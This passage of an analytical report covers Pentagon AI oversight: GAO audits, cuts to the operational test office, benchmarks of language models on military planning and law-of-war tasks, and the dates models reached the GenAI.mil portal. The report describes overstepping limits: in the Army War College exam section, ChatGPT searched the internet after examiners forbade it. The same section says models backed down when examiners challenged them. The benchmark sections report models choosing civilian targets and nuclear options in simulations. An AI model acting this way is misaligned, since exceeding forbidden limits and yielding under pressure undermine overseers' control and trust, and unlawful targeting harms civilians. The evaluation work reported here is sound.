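Those percentages count finished tasks, which can be modest. One of the first the department completed required each component to appoint or hire a Responsible AI lead. The central office had no measure of how well the department was implementing Responsible AI, so completing all 64 lines would not have shown that any system had become more reliable.

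### Ten uses of AI

To see what happens inside projects, GAO surveyed ten organisations between June 12 and August 14, 2025, and asked each about one use of AI. It chose the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps; three defence agencies that work on intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction; and the special operations and cyber commands. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

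Several questions concerned the Responsible AI tenets, six priorities that the deputy secretary set out in May 2021 for putting the department's ethical principles into practice. The tenets cover areas such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown of the answers.

| Question | Answers from the ten organisations |
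|---|---|
| Do any requirements for this use match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four answered that none did |
| Will somebody continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven yes; three did not know |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes; four no |
| Have you taken any step to apply the governance tenet? | All ten had taken at least one |
| Does your guidance set up oversight bodies? | Nine had set them up or begun to |
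| Does your guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps, to varying degrees |

The answers about requirements are the most worrying. Requirements are the written list of what a system must do, which contractors build to and testers check against. If nothing on the list reflects the tenets, a system can meet every requirement without anyone checking, for example, whether operators can detect unintended behaviour. Czyz offered two qualifications to NPR. Some projects were at an early stage, so their requirements may have been incomplete. The tenets also come from a memorandum, which has less force than a department instruction, so a team that omits them from its requirements may not be breaking a rule.

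The three "don't know" answers on monitoring matter more for frontier models than for older software. When a developer replaces a hosted model, changed outputs may be the first sign of a problem, and a team with no monitoring plan may miss them.

The six "yes" answers on risk are mildly encouraging, because reviews are partly meant to find risks. The four "no" answers are harder to interpret, because those offices may have looked for risks and found none, or may not have looked. The organisations did best on questions about committees and guidance and worse on questions about the system itself, but ten answers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

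Two written comments describe obstacles that directly affect frontier models. The Marine Corps respondent reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where many of the most sensitive uses would be. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force respondent complained that industry's proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If the developer will not release that information, the department cannot meet its own traceability principle, even with more staff in the Responsible AI Division.

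GAO warned that its sample cannot show how common these answers are across the department. Respondents were also describing their own organisations' work, which people usually judge more generously, so the unfavourable answers are probably more reliable. GAO updated its project descriptions until March 2026, but the survey closed five months before the January 2026 memorandum, so it cannot show how the 30-day target has affected reviews.

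GAO recommended that the central office give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing. One was to set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed and promised in August 2024 to label AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026. By September 2025, it had sent GAO no further information. Until it finishes that work, it will struggle to count the qualified reviewers it already has.

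The Pentagon accepted both new recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by October 22, only eight days after publication. The department agreed to address a staffing shortage that its own officials did not expect to fix during the restructuring, which is a more serious reason for doubt.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The operational test office has had much larger cuts. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it to reduce its civilian staff and eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by statute. He wrote in the order that an internal review had found functions that did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year (MeriTalk,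 *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*).

He gave a broader reason in a speech at the National War College that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). On this view, buying some flawed equipment is acceptable if it gets new equipment to troops sooner. The argument is strongest if the troops know about the flaws, which the test office is responsible for finding and recording.

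GAO examined the reorganisation between January and June 2026, using staffing data, documents and interviews. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order and had filled 106 of them. Hegseth cut the authorised number to 30, and it later recovered to 45. GAO gives this breakdown by unit:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
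| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column adds up to 89 because it leaves out 37 posts, presumably in units that the reorganisation closed. Military Times reported that one closed unit covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, so it might have handled questions about testing AI. The cyber unit has almost returned to its old size, which should help with AI security because its staff know how attackers get into military systems. The land unit has kept about a quarter of its posts.

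The office also oversees fewer programmes. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, been cancelled or been merged with others, and the office removed some because it decided they no longer needed its oversight. The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post was about two before the cuts, almost six when staffing was lowest, and just under four in January 2026. These ratios include administrative posts and leave out military staff, so they are only a rough guide to workload.

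Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Expertise was lacking in areas such as electronic warfare. The order also ended support from a contractor, the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, within seven days. The institute managed the department's raw test data, and the stoppage disrupted access to it for about two months. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

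The reorganisation also removed the senior civilian deputy directors, who ranked roughly level with a two-star general. Action officers of a lower grade took on the deputy roles alongside their existing work. Rank matters because these deputies may have to tell a general that a favoured weapon has failed its test. The office's director told GAO that he was trying to turn the roles into senior supervisory posts.

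The action officers warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The cuts make it more likely that nobody finds and records a weapon's existing flaws. A crew that hasn't been told its sensor fails in heavy rain can't plan around the problem and may discover it in combat. The officers who gave these warnings had just lost colleagues and gained work, and GAO described the risk without confirming any case of it. But the lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring, because the office most likely to document one had lost most of its staff.

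William LaPlante, who led Pentagon acquisition in the Biden administration, defended the office in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He said the department needs it "to tell you that you tested right", because programme managers and manufacturers may not. His support carries some weight because the office checks the kind of programmes he was responsible for.

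### Programmes outside the office's view

Even before the cuts, the office's coverage was weak in the middle tier of acquisition, the faster route for prototypes and proven designs. Congress gave it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programmes, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. Action officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational testing and live-fire testing, in which testers check how well a weapon destroys its target and survives attack. GAO did not report that any service had chosen the route for that reason. The office has no explicit legal duty to cover middle-tier programmes, so a new command vehicle with a built-in AI model could reach troops this way without the office examining it.

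A department-wide chatbot licence is even less likely to come before the office, which oversees weapons programmes. Restoring all 126 posts would strengthen checks on models inside missiles or command systems, but would do little to strengthen checks on those that headquarters staff use to draft plans. Nobody has published a count of how many of the department's 378 reported AI uses fall under the 173 programmes on the office's list.

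GAO made no formal recommendations in this study. It raised three matters for Congress to consider:

- whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier and classified programmes;
- whether the director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts to provide the oversight that Congress expects;
- whether the department needs its own store of test data and more secure workspace for the office.

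The Pentagon sent technical comments, and by June 2026 the office was analysing its workforce and workload. Congress had asked for a report on how the reorganisation was affecting testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act becoming law. The office missed that deadline and had still not delivered the report by May. The fiscal 2026 defence act also requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, but its budget faces a proposed cut of two-thirds.

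### The end of the public test reports

The public can also see less of the office's remaining work. The office used to publish an annual report of its findings on major weapons programmes. By July 31, 2026, it had removed all of these unclassified reports from its website, according to an August 12 letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Senator Warren's office, 2026). *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* also reported the removal on August 31 (Terrill, 2026).

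Warren and Norcross cite a law that requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the report, with no limits on who may read it. The passage they quote does not mention a website, so the office might comply by sending the document to Congress without posting it. The two lawmakers argue that Congress has always intended the public to have the reports. They asked Hegseth to restore the old ones, resume publication and explain what analysis was behind the removal. Both are Democrats who opposed the reorganisation, so their claim that the department wanted to avoid disclosure needs more caution than their account of what disappeared.

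The removal matters for AI because the annual reports were one of the few places where outsiders could read independent judgements of how military systems performed. Without them, the public has to rely more on statements from the Pentagon and its suppliers, both of which have reasons to present new systems favourably. It will also be harder to tell whether the smaller office finds fewer problems than before, because that requires comparing old reports with new ones.

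Warren and Norcross also wrote that the department had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation, and asked who had calculated the $300 million savings figure. That is more than $3 million for each of the 96 posts Hegseth abolished, so most of the savings would have to come from something other than salaries, probably contracts.

### Whether earlier testing would speed delivery

Hegseth justifies the cuts by arguing that test oversight causes delay. Programmes that run late often blame testing, but GAO argued in its December 2025 study of testing policies that testing usually exposes problems that were there from the start. Programmes test their optimistic assumptions late, then have to redesign something already half built. Testing in small rounds from the beginning would find the same faults while they are still cheap to fix.

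GAO compared the department's policies with four practices it had identified at leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, use detailed digital copies of the product, and collect user feedback throughout. The auditors read policies across the department and the services, reviewed documents from eight weapons programmes and visited three test organisations. They left out non-binding guidance because programmes can ignore it.

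The policies for major weapons and middle-tier programmes, which account for most of the department's weapons spending, largely lacked the four practices. Those for software and urgent purchases contained more of them. This is fairly good news for frontier models, which the department is more likely to buy as software, but a model built into a new vehicle could fall under the weaker policies.

The department revised its acquisition rules in 2020 to deliver equipment sooner, but its major programmes have not become faster on average. In 2019, GAO found that 82 major programmes expected to take an average of 10 years to deliver a first usable capability. By June 2025, the average for 79 programmes was about 12 years. The two groups contain different programmes, so the figures do not show that the new rules caused the increase.

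GAO's findings do not prove that early testing would be faster. GAO took its practices from successful companies, which may deliver quickly for other reasons. It found little evidence of those practices in the documents of the eight defence programmes, so it could not compare programmes that tested early with those that did not.

The advice also needs adapting for a commercial model. A company that finds a fault in its own product can change the design and test it again, but the convoy planners' headquarters cannot retrain the frontier model it licenses. If the model misreads fuel reports, the headquarters can change its instructions or the software around it, or keep using the old version for as long as the developer offers it. Early involvement would still help, because testers who took part in writing the contract could ask for access to each new version before its public release and run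 their 300 stored planning problems before the 30 days began.

GAO made 13 recommendations to the defence secretary and the heads of the three military departments, mostly to write these practices into binding policy. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In November 2025, after GAO had sent its draft to the department for comment, Hegseth ordered a wider overhaul of acquisition that would modernise test facilities, simplify test requirements and reduce test oversight. The first two aims fit well with GAO's advice, but GAO did not assess the order. By August 12, 2026, the department had acted on none of the recommendations, according to Senator Warren's office.

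### What buyers learn from earlier purchases

Contract terms determine much of what testers can do later, so it helps buyers to know what worked in earlier purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security each made four, the Department of Veterans Affairs made three, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, made two. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved.

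The auditors chose the four defence cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to get a mix of technologies and contract types. The cases are therefore not a representative sample, and outsiders cannot see the list to judge how typical they are. The contracts also end before the Pentagon's June 2025 agreement with OpenAI. GAO looked at the best-known purchases of fiscal 2025 in less depth.

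Some agencies identified a need and then looked for a supplier. In other cases, a company offered a capability before the agency had written any specific requirement for AI. This can uncover a useful tool quickly, but it leaves testers without a list of what the tool must do. It may also increase the chance of a project like the four in the October survey, where no requirement matched the Responsible AI tenets.

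Many agencies bought AI as a service, with the supplier continuing to provide the capability and its outputs. Such purchases need contract terms on testing, data rights and monitoring that last as long as the service. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases. The White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned through an online library run by the General Services Administration. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they were not ready to contribute because their policies did not require them to collect lessons.

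GAO recommended that each agency add that requirement, and all four, including the Pentagon, agreed. The change would cost little compared with filling seven specialist posts or rebuilding the test office. If one defence programme negotiated a good clause on testing new model versions, the next could copy it instead of finding out that it needed one only after its own model had changed.

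## What controlled tests of models on military tasks show

Researchers at universities, think tanks and the Army War College have done what GAO's auditors did not and tested the models themselves. They asked language models to plan attacks, apply the law of war or advise governments in a nuclear crisis. Few people do this work. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* found that only about 2 per cent of benchmarking studies on language models concern defence, and most of those deal with cyberattacks and biosecurity. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.)

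A test score applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and the Pentagon has changed suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that all work on Maven had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Test results for Anthropic's Claude therefore no longer describe the models available to Maven's users.

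### Legal compliance in WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (March 2026) is the test closest to a commander's planning work. Li, Wang and colleagues built its 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places, cut large wars down to single engagements, and discarded scenarios that models appeared to have memorised. The model plays a tactical commander and drafts a course of action. The scenarios include legal problems, such as a military target next to a protected building.

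The researchers mainly scored decision quality and legal compliance. They marked decision quality out of ten, with three points for choosing the right targets, three for assigning suitable forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops, then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. The compliance score is the percentage of legally constrained decisions in which the model stayed within the law. Three military law experts wrote the checklists, and three language models applied them, deciding legal questions by majority vote.

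The team tested nine models in January and February 2026.

| Model | Type | Compliance score | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large, open | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Large, open | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Large, open | 75.6% | 5.1% |
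| Qwen3.5-4B | Small | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Small | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Small | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best model broke the law in 8 per cent of constrained decisions. Across all models, the most common violations were disproportionate force (38 per cent) and attacks on protected sites (27 per cent). Models that identified the relevant legal limits more often also complied more often, so many violations probably began with a failure to identify a limit. Reasoning at length before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do it.

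How often a model refused did not reliably indicate how lawfully it acted. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude but complied with the law less often. The closed models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable.

The models also performed worse when intelligence was poor. Claude's decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when the researchers deleted 40 per cent of the sentences in a scenario, and to 0.52 when they deleted 60 per cent. Replacing 40 per cent of the tactical information with conflicting reports did more damage than deleting 60 per cent of the sentences, lowering Claude's score to 0.48. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other instead of flagging the conflict, as a careful staff officer would have done.

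Claude, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 were both tested and used as judges, which weakens the scoring. Li and colleagues compared five models' judgements with those of human experts on 27 scenarios. On average, the models matched the experts 88.9 per cent of the time with the checklists and 71.1 per cent without them. Judges that are wrong in about one case in nine cannot reliably distinguish Claude's score of 92.0 per cent from GPT-5.4 Pro's 88.5, but they can distinguish either from Llama-3.2-3B's 31.0.

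### Models compressed for small hardware

Engineers can use quantisation to fit a model onto a forward unit's own equipment. This stores the numbers inside the model less precisely, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. Li and colleagues ran the three small models on a gaming laptop at different levels of precision.

| Model | Compliance, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Decision quality, 16-bit to 4-bit |
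|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 27.0% | 14.5% | 0.19 to 0.15 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 23.5% | 12.0% | 0.22 to 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 0.17 to 0.10 |

Compliance fell by 62 to 76 per cent of its original level, and decision quality fell by 21 to 45 per cent. Even when compressed to 4 bits, the models took 17 to 20 seconds on average and met the researchers' five-second limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios.

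These models performed poorly as commanders even before compression. The experiment did not test compressed versions of the larger models, so it does not show how much performance a frontier model would lose. Still, the results give programme offices a good reason to test the compressed copy that goes into a vehicle, even if the department has already approved the full-size version.

### Civilian targets in simulated wars

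In WARBENCH, a model produces one plan at a time. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in a longer conflict. In each simulation, a single model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns. On every turn, the model chose up to three actions for each country from a list of 30, including diplomatic messages, cyber operations and air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten in each of three regions, for a total of 90.

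The study measures legal risk in two ways. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes per simulation on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. These strikes break the principle of distinction, which forbids attackers from aiming at civilians. The dual-use target rate counts strikes on places such as power plants and railway stations, which may be lawful depending on the circumstances. To measure harm, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of casualties, averaged from three historical attacks. The expected number is 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

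| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.03–4.91 | 0.41–2.59 | 0.11–1.69 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Llama 3.1 was clearly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 to strike a civilian target at least once. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 could be due to chance, as could the differences in dual-use strikes. For the three models combined, expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a single-question test would have missed.

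Drinkall warns that the set-up may have encouraged aggression, since half of the 30 actions were strikes. There were also no human players for comparison. The results are better evidence of how these three models differ than of what any of them would do in a real headquarters, and all three are old by late-2026 standards.

A model can answer questions about the law correctly and still choose an unlawful target. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most of them small or old, on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Scores ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Yet GPT-4o had struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. Each question pointed to the rule at issue, whereas in the simulations the model had to apply the rule without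 a reminder.

### Nuclear crises and the design of the game

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) put frontier models in charge of opposing states in seven crisis scenarios. The models chose from 30 steps, up to strategic nuclear war, and 95 per cent of the simulations included the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported a very different result that September. Their AI players wrote their own moves and set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after the analysts gave one side extra nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the analysts told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson played only a few games of each version, and their design differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they cannot say which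 difference mattered. Their result still raises the possibility that the design of the game affected earlier results more than the model did. Drinkall's list of actions may have influenced the results in the same way.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August, reports a much larger test. The team, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Almost all of these were threats. The average share was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States, though some of that difference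 may reflect the countries' real policies.

The team asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once would not know that the next answer might differ. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, so consistency does not prove restraint.

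### Official tests and newer models

*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (2026) reports the clearest public result from inside the Pentagon. In February and March 2026, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton gave four models the oral examination that the college uses for senior officers, and all four passed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.98 out of a possible 4.33, ahead of ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.2 (both 3.38) and Gemini 3.1 (3.28).

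The conversation exposed faults that a written quiz would probably miss. Every model's answers got worse as the exam went on, and all four models tended to back down when an examiner challenged them. ChatGPT searched the internet after the examiners had forbidden it. The study concluded that the models were not ready for roles in which leaders depend on them in high-stakes situations. Only eight examiners took part, and all knew they were grading AI. Each also graded the same model several times, so Claude's 16 grades are not fully independent, which weakens the evidence for its lead.

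Leading US developers have agreed to submit models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported in May 2026 that these tests cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They assess the dangers a model could create, so they would not show whether it can plan a supply convoy. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes another programme, announced in July, that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Private test data makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. By early December 2026, no results on military tasks had come to light from either programme, nor had any Pentagon scores for the models on its own networks. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reported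 that the department has sought proposals for an evaluation system.

Academic tests of the newest models are also scarce. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (October 2026) had models direct the defence of a simulated airspace. In one example, the low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite treated a civilian camera drone as an approaching threat, while the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol recognised the drone from the picture and advised against intercepting it. One example cannot establish an error rate, but it illustrates why a result for a cheap model may not apply to an expensive one.

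### How many trials a safety claim needs

Rare failures are hard to rule out. Suppose the convoy planners want to show that their assistant routes trucks over a closed bridge in fewer than 1 in 1,000 plans. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n*. The planners would therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

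If the assistant passes all 300 of the headquarters' stored problems, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent, which is ten times the 1 in 1,000 that the planners claim. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 plans would pass all 300 problems about 74 per cent of the time. To support their claim, the planners need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the assistant fails one, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

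Writing that many realistic problems would take much longer than running them. Each WARBENCH scenario took three to five hours of checking and expert work, so 3,000 would take 9,000 to 15,000 hours, or roughly five to eight years of one person's working time. To run them all within the Pentagon's 30 days, testers would have to complete 100 a day, which is easy if a computer can mark the answers. A program can check whether a route crosses a closed bridge, but it is less reliable at judging whether an attack is proportionate. Automated judges that are wrong in one case in nine could not confirm a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

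The trials also have to be independent. The 380,000 answers in the nuclear benchmark came from only 151 scenarios, and answers to the same scenario tend to resemble each other. Jensen and colleagues therefore treated the scenario, not the answer, as the unit of analysis. Similarly, asking one convoy question 3,000 times would show how the assistant handles that convoy but very little about how it handles others.

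An update restarts the count of clean trials because those trials tested the old version, and even a better model can have new faults. Rerunning a small sample isn't enough. If the headquarters gives both versions its 300 stored problems and every result matches, then by the same rule the versions could still differ on up to 1 in 100 problems, again ten times the failure rate the planners want to rule out.

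Test results still hold for parts of the system that an update doesn't change, so engineers could add a separate program that rejects any route over a closed bridge, whatever the model proposes. They could test that program thoroughly once and rely on the result through every model update. To check the model's own behaviour, the practical approach is to store the 3,000 problems and rerun them all after each update.

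### What the laboratory leaves out

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the trials resemble real use, and all of these experiments simplify real use. WARBENCH's scenarios are tidy written summaries, whereas a real headquarters has duplicate reports, old maps and fuel figures entered in the wrong column. Deleting sentences at random imitates some of this, but real gaps are seldom random; for example, the unit in most trouble may be the one that stops reporting.

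Most of the experiments also leave out the operators. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an Army War College wargame in July 2025 in which a staff team asked for a plan from Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The plan ignored limits on resources, and the team took about 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one officer still deferred to the machine. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but a test of GPT-4o alone would have shown only that the plan was bad, not how long trained people would follow it. Operators who catch errors can also make a system safer than its score suggests.

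Outside researchers usually test the public version of a model. The military version may have different instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each configuration separately. Tools could improve results, for example by giving a model accurate distances, but they don't always fix a model's weaknesses. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) found that Donovan was weak at calculation and at reasoning about geography.

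The most serious omission is a real adversary. Li and colleagues inserted contradictory reports at random, but an enemy would choose the most damaging ones. This also undermines the sample-size calculation, because a fault that appears in 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests could appear in every request once an enemy learns how to trigger it. More random trials would not fix that, so the department also needs adversarial testing.

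### How far buyers should trust the scores

Imperfect tests can still help a buyer choose. All the models in an experiment face the same artificial conditions, so a large gap between them can be informative even if the absolute scores are wrong. Drinkall argues that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk, and the spread from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent of simulations supports this. Without such tests, buyers may have to rely on weaker evidence, such as users' impressions. In September 2026, Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster, as Vincent reported. Those impressions matter for daily use, but they don't show whether a model's answers comply with the law of war.

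Comparisons between models are less useful when the models differ little or the task changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the nuclear benchmark's escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A buyer who wants a logistics assistant would learn little from either result.

The case against relying on scores is that officials may treat a high one as permission to use a model, even though a model that scores 95 per cent on a law-of-war quiz could still bomb a hospital in a simulation. Developers can also train on a benchmark once it is public, so later scores may rise without any improvement in the model's performance in the field. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, also doubts that current scores are good enough. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen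 risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf argued that four commercial models the Pentagon was buying would probably not meet the usual defence thresholds for critical systems.

Both arguments are sound if buyers use the tests mainly to reject models. Buyers should keep a model away from targeting systems if it breaks the law in most WARBENCH decisions, even with clear written information and no enemy interference. Models that do well should then go through a harder test with their intended users. CSIS proposes studies that compare the same task with and without AI. The convoy planners could run one during their week-long exercise by giving the assistant to only half of the staff officers. If the other half produced equally good plans, there would be little reason to rush the next version into use.

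## How long models took to reach military users

The Pentagon announces when it signs agreements with AI companies and when it opens their products to staff, but it does not publish the dates on which a model enters and passes review. The time between the two announcements gives a rough measure of the delay for Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. These dates mostly concern office work on an unclassified portal, so they give little indication of how quickly models reach vehicles or secret networks.

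### The 2025 agreements

The Pentagon announced a prototype agreement with OpenAI on June 16, 2025, and similar awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. Each of the four awards has a ceiling of $200 million, according to the Chief Digital and AI Office's announcement (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the department can spend on each award, not the amount it has paid.

The agreements covered prototypes, mainly of AI agents, and the public descriptions included no commitment to provide a chatbot for every employee. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* reported that OpenAI's work was due to finish in July 2026 and could lead to a production agreement.

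Some military users already had frontier models by then. In July 2025 the joint commands and the defence secretary's staff could use several through an Army service that ran on Ask Sage's software. Others had access through Maven and the department's data platforms. The dates below therefore show when a model reached the general workforce, and a few users may already have had an earlier version for months.

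### Three products on one portal

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government. It had certified every tool on the portal for controlled unclassified information at impact level 5, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Staff saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, cited earlier reporting that the rollout was hasty and that some staff had not known it was coming. Many suspected a hoax, a virus or a cybersecurity test.

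ChatGPT took much longer. The Pentagon and OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT would join the portal, and OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described a custom version running in an authorised government cloud. The Pentagon gave no date and did not address data leaks or factual errors, as Harper (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*. On June 16 an OpenAI manager, Mohammed Husain, told a conference that he expected an announcement in "early July", according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). The product, called ChatGPT Mil, opened on August 31, about eight weeks later than Husain had forecast. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has publicly explained the delay.

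Grok took even longer to reach users. The Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI on December 22, 2025, to bring Grok to the portal, and the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* set a target of "early 2026". Grok for Government opened in August, on the same day as ChatGPT Mil, which was five months late even if "early 2026" meant the end of March. The original plan also included live information from the social network X, but the Pentagon did not mention X at the launch, so it is unclear whether users have that feed.

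Press reports can hide these delays. In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described Grok as already on the site, apparently treating the December agreement as a launch. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, published by the Pentagon's own news service, dates the launch to August 31. Relying on the February report would put Grok's delay at zero instead of more than eight months.

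### The delays against the 30-day target

The table leaves a cell empty where no date is public or where the missing date prevents a calculation.

| Product | Model's public release | Addition announced | Level 5 clearance | Open to portal users | Announcement to opening | Public release to opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | | December 9, 2025 | | December 9, 2025 | 0 days | |
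| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | | | April 2026 | | About 56 days |
| ChatGPT Mil | | February 9, 2026 | | August 31, 2026 | 203 days | |
| Grok for Government | | December 22, 2025 | | August 31, 2026 | 252 days | |

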